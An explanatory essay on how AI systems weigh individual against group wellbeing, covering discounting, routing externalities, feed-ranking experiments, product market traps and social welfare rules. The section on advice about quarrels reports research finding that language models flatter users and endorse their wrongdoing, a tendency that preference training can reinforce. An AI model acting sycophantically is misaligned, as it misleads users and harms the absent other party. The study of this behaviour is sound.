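# Trade-offs between individual and group wellbeing when AI systems optimise over time

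## What does an AI system trade off when it optimises for wellbeing?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. An AI system optimises for wellbeing when it picks the available action that scores best on some measure of how people's lives go. Most such systems affect more than one person, more than once. For example, a tutoring program works with a whole class for a year, and a hospital's scheduling software sets which patients wait each morning. The measure therefore has to specify how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, and how much wellbeing today counts against wellbeing next year.

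According to *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), a chatbot's training objective determines by default over what period wellbeing is measured, whose interests are represented, and what role the assistant should play towards the user. Designers can therefore make these choices without noticing. The paper argues that success is currently defined as whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn, and that effects on other people mostly go unseen.

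### The wellbeing of a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" more broadly than doctors do, so it may include friendship or achievement as well as health. Wellbeing differs from other kinds of value because it is good *for* someone. A gift to charity may be morally admirable and may help those who receive it, but we can't conclude from this that giving was good for the donor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also distinguishes wellbeing at a particular time from wellbeing across a whole life, since a good life can contain some very bad years. Philosophers dispute whether the order of the good and bad years matters too.

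They also disagree about what wellbeing is, and their views are usually divided into three accounts. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain. Their critics cite Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and ask whether plugging in would be best for you. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This view suited economists because they could infer preferences from choices without measuring mental states. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the drug then satisfies. Taking it would satisfy many desires, but you would have no reason to start. Objective list theorists name goods such as knowledge and friendship that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them, which exposes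 the theorists to the charge of elitism.

The definition of wellbeing affects what an AI system should do. If someone watches videos until two in the morning because she enjoys it, her night counts as a success when wellbeing is measured by momentary pleasure or revealed preference, but not when it is measured by her sleep, her friendships or her own considered wish to go to bed earlier. Anderson and colleagues don't endorse any one philosophical doctrine, but for their purposes they define wellbeing by longer-run functioning and life outcomes, so a painful training session can count towards an athlete's wellbeing.

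### The wellbeing of a group

There is less agreement about what wellbeing means for a group than for an individual. The simplest approach is to add up the members' wellbeing or take the average. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, draws on the philosopher Ben Bradley to describe a problem with each. A total favours large groups, so a large enough population whose lives are barely good scores higher than a billion people who are extremely well off. An average avoids that problem, but one person can raise it sharply. Bradley compares 100 moderately well-off people with a second population of 99 unhappy people plus George, who is doing extraordinarily well. If, for illustration, the first 100 are at 5 each, the 99 at −1 and George at 700, the second population has the higher average (6.01 against 5), although everyone in it except George is worse off than everyone in the first. A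 system that optimises for a total or an average will make one person worse off whenever that brings others a larger gain.

The distribution of wellbeing across a group is separate from the amount. A town where everyone's wellbeing is 5 has the same average as a town where half the people are at 9 and half are at 1. Anyone who prefers the first town because it is more equal will sometimes have to ask a well-off person to give up more than anyone else gains.

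Some goods belong to no member in particular. The Encyclopedia of Global Justice gives the examples of sharing a culture, speaking a language and playing a team sport, which nobody can do alone. Trust is similar, since it exists between people. According to *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving*, the philosopher Charles Taylor called such things "irreducibly social goods" because describing individuals one by one doesn't fully capture them. He contrasted them with public goods. A flood wall, for example, protects a whole street, but each house benefits individually.

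Shared goods can conflict with individual wellbeing in two ways. Many choices that suit each person can together erode a shared good. Anderson and colleagues worry, for example, that answers tailored to each user erode the common stock of facts that people need in order to argue with one another at all. Protecting a shared good can also leave a member of the group worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* includes, among its examples of rights people often claim for groups, a linguistic group's right to have its language usable in public life. A parent in that group might think her child would be better off at a school that teaches in the majority language.

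Finally, a group may have interests of its own, separate from those of its members. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, imagines a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and stockholder gains, but the company loses assets. Wiland's example is a manufacturing firm whose success might consist only in how many widgets it makes, regardless of what happens to its workers.

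Philosophers disagree about whether such interests amount to wellbeing. Some hold that a group's wellbeing depends only on its members' wellbeing, others that it depends partly or wholly on something else, such as success in a mission. It is also possible that only individuals can fare well or badly. Wiland suspects that the answer varies with the kind of group, and finds the last view plausible for a crowd waiting outside a Walmart. The main objection to group wellbeing is that companies feel nothing. Takahashi replies that most theories of wellbeing do not require feeling. If wellbeing consists in satisfied desires, an organisation with goals and a procedure for making decisions can do well or badly by its own standards. This reply will persuade only people who already accept that a firm's goals are desires of the relevant kind, and Takahashi inclines towards giving groups only partial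 moral status. A designer can leave the question open, because an assistant that improves a company's finances while the company's staff or customers become worse off is a problem on any of these views.

Wiland raises the possibility that you may be better off simply because your department is thriving, and not only because of the pay or pleasant colleagues that come with it. If so, your own score depends partly on the group's, and the designer cannot score individuals first and combine the scores afterwards.

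### Objectives, rewards and policies

Optimisation means searching for the best outcome according to an objective function, which *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes as a method for expressing the desirability of any possible solution as a single number. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small example of optimisation over time, in which an AI scheduling assistant works for a manager and keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots.

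At any moment the assistant faces a *state*: the day of the week, the rooms still free, the requests waiting. It has some *actions* available, such as booking the large room, booking the small one, or leaving both alone. The action, together with some luck (a client cancels), produces the next state. After each step the assistant receives a *reward*, a number that its designer has defined, for instance one point for every meeting that the manager holds in a suitable room. A *policy* is a rule that tells the assistant what to do in each state. The *objective* is the quantity that a good policy makes as large as possible, usually the expected sum of all rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number usually between 0 and 1:

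r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose booking the large room today allows three meetings but uses up the manager's allowance for tomorrow, leaving none for that day, while the small room allows one meeting today and three tomorrow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the large room scores 3 and the small room scores 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the assistant books the small one. With γ = 0.5, the small room scores only 2.5, so the assistant books the large one. Choosing the right value of γ, and deciding whose patience it should reflect, is as much an ethical question as an engineering one.

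Together, these states, actions, chances, rewards and discounting form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and the action. The past matters only if the state includes it. If a colleague lost the room on each of the last three Mondays and the calendar holds no record of it, a policy based only on the calendar cannot compensate her.

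In fact nothing in this reward refers to the colleague at all. Her cancelled meetings cost the assistant no points. Yang and colleagues give the situation a formal shape, with a user, a bystander and an assistant whose training objective contains only the user's score. Their score is *empowerment*, meaning how strongly a person's own actions influence what happens later. It is a narrower thing than wellbeing, but the structure carries over. They measure the bystander's score afterwards, as an externality: an effect on others that the choice leaves out of account. They also mention, without studying it, an objective that would include both people:

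user's score + λ × bystander's score

When λ is 0, the assistant optimises only for the manager's wellbeing. A designer who never considers the colleague has still chosen this value. When λ is 1, a unit of wellbeing lost by the colleague cancels a unit gained by the manager.

Rewards are also proxies, because systems can't observe wellbeing directly and rely on clicks, ratings and survey answers instead. Stray uses public documents to reconstruct how Facebook approached this problem in 2018. The company changed its product teams' goal from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions", because research had linked active use of social media to better wellbeing and passive scrolling to worse. It asked a panel of thousands of people what they had found meaningful, built a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, and ranked posts partly by those predictions. YouTube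 optimised for hours of viewing for years, and around 2015 it began to add users' answers about their satisfaction.

Facebook estimated that changes to its video recommendations and other quality changes in late 2017 cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. That estimate doesn't establish whether anyone was better off. Stray found no public account of how the new prediction model affected even Facebook's own survey measure, which he judged far from a complete measure of a person's wellbeing, let alone a community's.

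In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. They describe it as many goods, including health, meaning, character and close relationships, with trade-offs that people should weigh for themselves. A system that hides its designer's weights would steer users towards somebody else's idea of a good life. This is a strong argument against a hidden formula, but it does less to settle conflicts between people. Ann may decide how to balance career and friendship in her own life, but her decision cannot determine how much her career should count against Ben's.

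### The operator, the user and everyone else

Alignment usually refers to the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment by whose goals those are. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of externalities. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society and take into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

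Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and then learns that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he specified was too narrow to capture what he wanted. If he does not care and keeps running it, the system has done what its operator wanted and the failure is social. The software may be identical in both cases, so better engineering alone cannot fix the second, which would also require giving Mark a reason to care or a rule he has to follow.

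A socially aligned system can leave some people worse off. Korinek and Balwit allow that a system which creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having, while many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful whatever their benefits. Ideally, a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into one score for the group, would weigh the gains against the harms. But people disagree about what society should prefer, so Korinek and Balwit use a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if its choices do not contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. If people agree that option A is better than both B and C, but have no common view on which of B and C is better, a socially aligned system must not choose B or C over A. The definition does not determine how it should choose between B and C.

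Many conflicts between one person's wellbeing and another's fall into that gap. The gap also widens as groups grow, since large groups agree on less than small ones do. And a system can be socially aligned at one scale but not at a larger one. For example, a company's AI may serve all of the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers at the expense of a rival's.

When a company offers a chatbot to the public, the company is the operator and the person typing is the user, and their interests can differ. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the legal idea of a fiduciary, who owes loyalty to the person in their care, as a trustee does. On that account, a developer has a conflict of interest whenever increasing engagement would not serve the user's welfare, because the developer profits from engagement and also controls the features that affect the user. The conflict exists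 even if no harm follows, and each reply may look helpful on its own. In the calendar case, the operator might be the firm that sells the assistant, the user is the manager, and the colleague without a room is a third party. Loyalty to the manager would resolve the firm's conflict of interest but would not help the colleague.

### Ann and Ben

The remaining difficulties appear even with two people, two periods and an operator who wants only to do right by both. Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, and each number in the table is one person's wellbeing in one period.

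| Policy | Ann, period 1 | Ann, period 2 | Ben, period 1 | Ben, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A and C have the same total, and B's is two points lower. Choosing between them means deciding whether A and C are equally good when the high numbers in C all go to Ann, and whether an even spread is worth two points and, if so, why. Treating Ann and Ben fairly also requires deciding whether to compare them within each period or over both periods together. If the second period is twenty years away, perhaps its numbers should count for less. Adding the numbers also assumes that a 9 for Ann is as much wellbeing as a 9 for Ben, and the table leaves out how each policy might affect the trust between them.

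## When does serving each user well leave the group worse off?

In the table for Ann and Ben, the system can set each person's wellbeing separately. But in many systems now in use, what Ann gets depends on what the system does for Ben and thousands of other people. An app can then give each user their best available option and still leave all of them no better off, or worse off, than they would be under another arrangement. Road traffic is the standard example because the loss can be calculated exactly.

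### Two roads into town

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute from a suburb to a city every morning on one of two roads. The first road always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 drivers and 60 minutes with all 1,000. A navigation app gives each driver the fastest route. The second road is faster as long as anyone is on the first, so the app keeps sending drivers to the second until all 1,000 are on it and every journey takes 60 minutes. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium* because no driver can save time by switching roads.

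If the app sent 500 drivers along each road instead, the second road would take 30 minutes and the average journey would take 45. No other split does better. With a share x of drivers on the second road, the average is

60(1 − x) + 60x × x = 60(1 − x + x²)

and this is lowest when x is one half. The even split also satisfies the *Pareto principle*, the requirement to prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one, since the drivers on the first road take 60 minutes just as they did before. But any of those 500 drivers could cut her journey to about 30 minutes by switching roads, and an app that promised her the fastest route would have to tell her so.

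The loss comes from an externality. When everyone is on the second road, each driver adds 0.06 minutes to everyone else's journey, a delay of under four seconds that nobody would notice. Moving one driver to the first road would save the other 999 a total of about an hour without lengthening her own journey. If the app's objective contains only her own travel time, it scores the two roads equally.

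Suppose the app scores each route by the driver's own time plus λ times the delay she causes to others, where λ is the weight from the calendar example. On the second road, her own time and the delay she causes are each 60x, so the app sends drivers there until 60x(1 + λ) = 60, which gives x = 1/(1 + λ). When λ is 0, everyone takes the second road and the average is 60 minutes. When λ is 1, half of them do, and the average is 45 minutes. When λ is ½, two thirds of them do, and the average is 46 minutes 40 seconds. Counting other people's time at half weight would therefore achieve almost nine tenths of the possible saving.

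Some drivers still have to take the slow road, and if the same 500 do so every day, they gain nothing from an arrangement that saves the others half an hour. If the app alternates, each driver averages 45 minutes. A driver on the slow road does worse than she could that morning, but everyone gains over two mornings, so whether the app serves her well depends on the period over which it measures her time. Alternating also requires a record of who took the slow road yesterday. Without one, the app could draw lots each morning, which would give everyone an expected journey of 45 minutes but would put some people on the slow road several days running. Neither method works if too many drivers ignore the app on their slow days.

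The ratio of 60 to 45, or 4/3, is a well-known upper limit that *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) attributes to Roughgarden and Tardos (2002). On networks where delay grows linearly with traffic, total travel time when everyone takes their own fastest route is never more than 4/3 of the lowest possible total. The two-road example reaches that limit. Real roads can jam more abruptly. If the second road took 60 minutes multiplied by the fourth power of the share of drivers on it, the best split would cut the average from 60 minutes to about 28. About two thirds of drivers would take 12 minutes and the rest would still take 60. Coordination would save more time in total, but whose turn it was to take the slow road would also matter much more.

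*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a freeway with smaller roads as the alternative. With no routing apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway, even though the smaller roads were faster. As more drivers used an app, traffic moved to the smaller roads until the travel times levelled out, at about 17 per cent app use. Drivers stuck on the freeway benefit, but people who already used the smaller roads or live on them do not. Stray gives the example of a navigation system that sends cars down a formerly quiet street, where the residents may never have used the app.

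Choosing a different app may not help much. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that the routes suggested by different services were between 68 and 97 per cent similar. Both papers rely on simulated traffic. Travel time is a fairly good proxy for wellbeing when everyone is commuting, but a poor one when someone in the queue is on the way to a hospital.

### What a feed does to its readers' politics

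Social media companies also optimise for one user at a time. The Facebook and YouTube changes described earlier were attempts to find a better measure of what each user gets. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, as it did at YouTube. The company began building its recommendation system in 2011, and in Stray's account Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer there, argued that it should maximise viewing time instead of the number of videos viewed. He reasoned that viewers were "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. His engineers then worked towards a billion hours of viewing a day, and looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2 per cent. In 2016 they found about 150 such changes. Google later added satisfaction surveys because, it acknowledged, someone who watches for longer is not necessarily having a positive experience.

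The interests of the company and its users did not always conflict. At one point YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a cooking pot. Viewing time had fallen by half a per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change. This is Goodrow's own account and covers only viewing time, so it is evidence that a better product can benefit the company, but only weak evidence about wellbeing.

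Stray objects that both companies survey individuals about their own experience. A discussion can be meaningful to everyone who joins in and still be bad for the people it is about. Average satisfaction can also rise while the people of one city become worse off. He also doesn't think letting users adjust their own feeds is the answer. Most people leave the settings alone, and even if everyone got exactly the feed they asked for, the result might not be good for the community.

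Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested part of this on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read these tweets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it had changed their view of their own side or the other side.

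The tweets the algorithm selected expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 for each), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Readers rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06) but rated its political tweets lower (0.18). Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. On political tweets, then, optimising for engagement went against both what readers wanted on reflection and the group's interest in civility.

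Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that shows people what they say they want by taking each person's twenty or so tweets and keeping the ten that the person had rated highest. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. However, almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Each reader got a more agreeable feed, but if everyone used one, people might hear less from their opponents while continuing to insult them.

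A small change reduced this problem. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets had the same score, and the first version of the simulated feed chose between them at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show readers more of their own side. Readers lost nothing by their own ratings. Among options that an individual likes equally, a designer can often find some that are better for the group, and it makes sense to try those before asking anyone to accept a loss.

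The audit measured momentary emotions and stated wishes, which are better measures of wellbeing than clicks but still rough ones. It also covered only about twenty tweets per person at one point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two ten-day experiments on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that changed their own feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four counted as polarising. In one experiment the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed, and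 in the other it inserted extra ones at random points. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. The first three days served as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer polarising posts finished 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more finished 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare these effects with about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. While using the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4, but these differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

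Here the same change largely served both the individual and the group, since it reduced people's anger and sadness while they used the feed and made them warmer towards their opponents. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had removed nothing from the feeds because that would have raised censorship concerns. They found no significant fall in engagement, but people shown fewer polarising posts reshared 0.46 per cent of what they saw, against 0.74 per cent in the control group, so a platform could not rule out a modest loss.

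Neither study measures how a ranking algorithm affects the group by changing what people write. An experiment that changes some users' feeds leaves the rest of the platform as it was, including the rewards for writing angry posts. If a ranking algorithm changes what people write, it also changes the control group's feeds, so comparing the two groups would miss that effect. Earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on polarisation, but Milli and colleagues point out that such trials cannot detect effects of this kind.

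### A platform that its users would pay to remove

To find out whether a product is good for a group, it helps to compare a world in which everyone has it with one in which nobody does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students about a version of that comparison. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked how much students would need if the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to stop. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to stop together.

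The researchers told students that a payment would later be drawn at random, and that they would receive the offer only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer honestly. More than 1,000 took part, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for people who already used each platform:

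| What happens on campus | Value of four weeks of TikTok | Value of four weeks of Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else keeps using it | $55 | $47 |
| Others are asked to stop, and some do | $39 | $37 |
| The choice is between everyone and no one | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. That user would need to be paid $55 to leave TikTok on their own, but would pay $24 for all the participants to leave together. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse, on average, than being on a campus where no participant uses it (−24 − 55 = −79). For Instagram the figure is $53. On this reading, much of the value people get from using these platforms is relief from a harm that other users create.

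Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they kept using it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of such Instagram users and 40 per cent of such TikTok users gave. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83 per cent were willing to pay to have it switched off. For comparison, only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without map apps.

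A company that tests its product on one user at a time would see only the first row of the table. It would also see demand rise if it made life harder for people without an account. The researchers mention that TikTok hides comments and X blocks full threads for people who are not logged in. Either practice might look like an improvement if the company measured user growth.

The size of the trap is uncertain. When the researchers asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent said yes, whereas 60 per cent had put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, the survey figure was higher, at 57 per cent compared with 46 per cent in the experiment. The experiment concerned a month without TikTok on one campus, which is different from a world without it, and some students may have liked the idea of a break. Willingness to pay is also only a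 proxy for wellbeing, since it depends on how much money a person has. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take time away from social media together.

Unlike splitting the drivers between the two roads, which made nobody worse off, switching off TikTok would take it away from many students who were glad to have it. The average is negative because the other students would gain more, in dollars, than these students would lose. A designer who relied on that average would therefore be accepting losses for some people in exchange for gains to others. The researchers think a ban for adults would probably be a mistake and prefer narrower measures, such as regulating the features that leave people worse off for staying away, or helping groups of friends to log off at the same time.

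### Advice about a quarrel

When someone asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, the reply also affects the other person in the quarrel, who neither takes part in the conversation nor rates the reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. They first compared the replies of 11 language models with human answers on more than 11,000 prompts, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often. One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The readers had blamed the person asking in every case, but the models on average endorsed that person's actions 51 per cent of the time.

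The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The sycophantic replies made people more certain they were right, and reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes and by 10 per cent in the real ones. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

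Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In both the imagined and the real disputes, they also trusted the source more and were more inclined to use it again. Language models are commonly trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If those people prefer to hear that they were right, the training will favour replies that say so. The harm to the friend or the flatmate is an externality in the same sense as the delay on the second road.

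The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect. If so, a designer could reduce the harm without making the assistant harsh. Using a warm, human-sounding tone rather than a neutral one made no significant difference to how willing people were to make amends.

The experiments compared replies that endorsed the user with replies that disapproved. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, the chatbot heard only one side of a real conflict, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The researchers measured intentions and ratings after a single exchange, not the wellbeing of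 the user or the other person.

It is also unclear how far the two people's interests conflict. A user who keeps a friend by apologising may be better off a month later. If so, the flattering reply was bad for her too, and the conflict was partly between her own short-term and long-term interests. If both people in the quarrel consulted an assistant and were told they were right, each would rate the conversation highly, and the friendship might end. Nobody in these experiments was in that position, but it becomes more likely as more people take their disputes to chatbots.

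Anderson and colleagues would deal with such cases by changing what developers train for. The objective in their proposed wellbeing mode would include constraints on harm to other people, damage to shared facts, and unfair differences in who gets challenged and who gets agreement. They have argued for this proposal but not yet tested it. Harms to others would be hard to measure, because the assistant usually knows about the other person only from what the user has typed.

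### The same good advice for everyone

An assistant can also leave a group worse off by giving many people the same good answer. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment, and there are two approaches. The first has a 50 per cent chance of working and the second has a 30 per cent chance, independently of the first. If an approach works, every laboratory that chose it succeeds. Each laboratory asks an AI assistant which approach is more likely to work, and the assistant correctly recommends the first. If all ten choose it, each has a 50 per cent chance of success, but the chance that any of them finds a treatment is also 50 per cent, because they succeed or fail together.

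If one laboratory took the second approach instead, the chance that somebody finds a treatment would rise to 65 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), but that laboratory's own chance would fall to 30 per cent. An assistant that maximises each laboratory's chance of success would never recommend this, however good its estimates were. The same could happen in creative work. If an assistant suggested the same strong plot to every novelist who asked, each book might be better than what its author would have written alone, but readers might have less to choose from.

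The conflict in the laboratory example depends on how the assistant defines success. Suppose each laboratory wants credit for the discovery, and laboratories that succeed by the same approach share one unit of credit equally. With all ten on the first approach, each can expect 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 of a unit. A laboratory that moved to the second approach could expect 0.3, because it would not have to share the credit. An assistant that considered how many others were on each approach would recommend the move purely in that laboratory's own interest. The move would also raise the chance of a treatment.

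## Can one person's wellbeing be compared with another's?

Wellbeing has no agreed unit, unlike time or money, and the choice of unit can decide which policy scores best. Suppose policy D leaves Ann at 2 and Ben at 5, while policy E leaves both at 4. The sums are 7 and 8, so a system that adds up wellbeing chooses E. If Ben's wellbeing is instead measured in units a third the size, his numbers triple. D becomes 2 and 15, E becomes 4 and 12, and the sums are 17 and 16. The system now chooses D, although neither policy has become better or worse for either person.

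Multiplying the scores avoids this. Tripling Ben's numbers triples both products, from 10 to 30 for D and from 16 to 48 for E, so their order stays the same.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could rank its options if all it knew was how each member ranked them. Majority voting can fail with only three people. If Ann ranks three options x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, x and Cara ranks them z, x, y, then two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the group has no best option.

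Arrow proved that the problem is general. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers whose systems allocate scarce resources, summarises his three conditions for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). No single person should always get their way. With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all three for every possible set of individual rankings.

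Amartya Sen showed that the result depends on how little the group knows. If the group can also judge that Ann is worse off than Ben, or that Ann would gain more than Ben would lose, more rules become possible. Knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough if each person's feelings are measured on a separate scale, because they can't then be compared between people.

Adler, who writes on social welfare functions and health policy, says that if two sets of numbers contain the same information about wellbeing, a rule should rank the options the same way using either set. The sum failed this test when we tripled Ben's scores, assuming that his units can't be compared with Ann's. If they can be compared, tripling only his scores loses information about how his wellbeing compares with hers, so the sum doesn't fail the test.

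### Four levels of comparability

Hall and colleagues set out four answers to what can be compared, and the rule that each one admits.

| What can be compared between people | Changes to the scores that lose no information | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | Any change that keeps all scores in order, applied to everyone alike | Maximin |
| Nothing | Rescaling or shifting each person's scores separately | Nash welfare |
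| Differences only | Rescaling everyone's scores by the same factor, and shifting each person's separately | Weighted sum |
| Levels and differences | Rescaling and shifting everyone's scores alike | Mean with an inequality term |

If a designer can compare only levels, she can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Cubing every score would then lose no usable information, but it turns D into 8 and 125 (sum 133) and E into 64 and 64 (sum 128), so D overtakes E again. Maximin still chooses E, because its worst-off person has 64 instead of 8. Comparing levels alone does not lead to maximin, though. Hall and colleagues point out that ranking outcomes by the median person, or even the best-off, would pass the same tests. To exclude those rules they add a fairness condition: a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse if the two keep their order.

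If nothing can be compared between people, the only rules that meet the remaining conditions follow one person's scores and ignore everyone else's. Nash welfare avoids this by relaxing the independence condition. It multiplies together people's gains over a reference point, such as what each person would have with no service. The products above used a reference point of 0 for both people. If Ben's were 3.5, his gains would be 1.5 under D and 0.5 under E, the products would be 3 and 2, and D would win. The designer therefore has to defend her choice of reference point, even though she no longer has to compare Ann with Ben.

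Another common remedy is to rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst available option counts as 0 and their best as 1. With only D and E available, they tie at 1 each. Adding a policy that leaves Ann at 0 and Ben at 4 makes D win by 1.5 to 1. If the added policy instead leaves Ann at 2 and Ben at 0, E wins by 1.8 to 1. The added policy scores 0 in both cases, so nobody would choose it. Hall and colleagues warn that anyone who can add or alter such options can manipulate the result.

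If gains and losses can be compared between people but levels of wellbeing cannot, the designer can still use a weighted sum. Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores changes the sums to 17 and 18, and E still wins. The designer needn't know whether Ben started out better off than Ann, because only gains and losses affect the ranking. The weights can make some people's gains count for more, but treating everyone alike requires equal weights.

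Comparing both levels and differences lets a designer combine the average with a measure of inequality. One version, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 (not the discount factor from earlier), is

(1 − γ) × average + γ × worst-off person's score

If the choice is between giving Ann 9 and Ben 1 or giving each of them 4.5, the unequal option scores 5 − 4γ and the equal one scores 4.5, so the equal option ranks higher when γ is above one eighth. The formula ranks options as the utilitarian sum does at γ = 0 and as maximin does at γ = 1. Information about wellbeing can therefore make more rules available, but choosing between them takes an ethical argument.

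### Whose solar panels to switch off

Hall and colleagues apply this to households that sell solar power. On sunny days a local grid may be unable to carry everything the panels could produce, so its operator has to cut some households' output. Texas lost about 8 per cent of its potential solar output to such cuts in 2018.

Suppose Ann and Ben could each produce 8 kilowatts, but Ben lives at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt puts twice as much strain on the grid. Ann's output plus twice Ben's cannot exceed 12. If the operator treats a kilowatt as worth the same to both, the rules give these results:

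| Rule | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (smallest total cut) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Nash welfare, with no output as the reference point | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Maximin (equal cuts) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose each kilowatt is worth three times as much to Ben, perhaps because his contract pays more. Maximising the sum would give him 6 kilowatts and Ann none, and maximin would give him 5.6 and Ann 0.8. Nash welfare would still give Ann 6 and Ben 3. Hall and colleagues recommend Nash welfare when the operator can't find out what a kilowatt is worth to each household. Maximising the sum may suit identical rooftop systems on the same tariff.

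An operator may know roughly how much a kilowatt is worth to each household without knowing the exact values. In this example, the sum favours Ann as long as a kilowatt is worth less than twice as much to Ben as to Ann. An operator who was confident of that could use the sum without a precise figure, and she would be ignoring something she knows if she treated the two households as incomparable.

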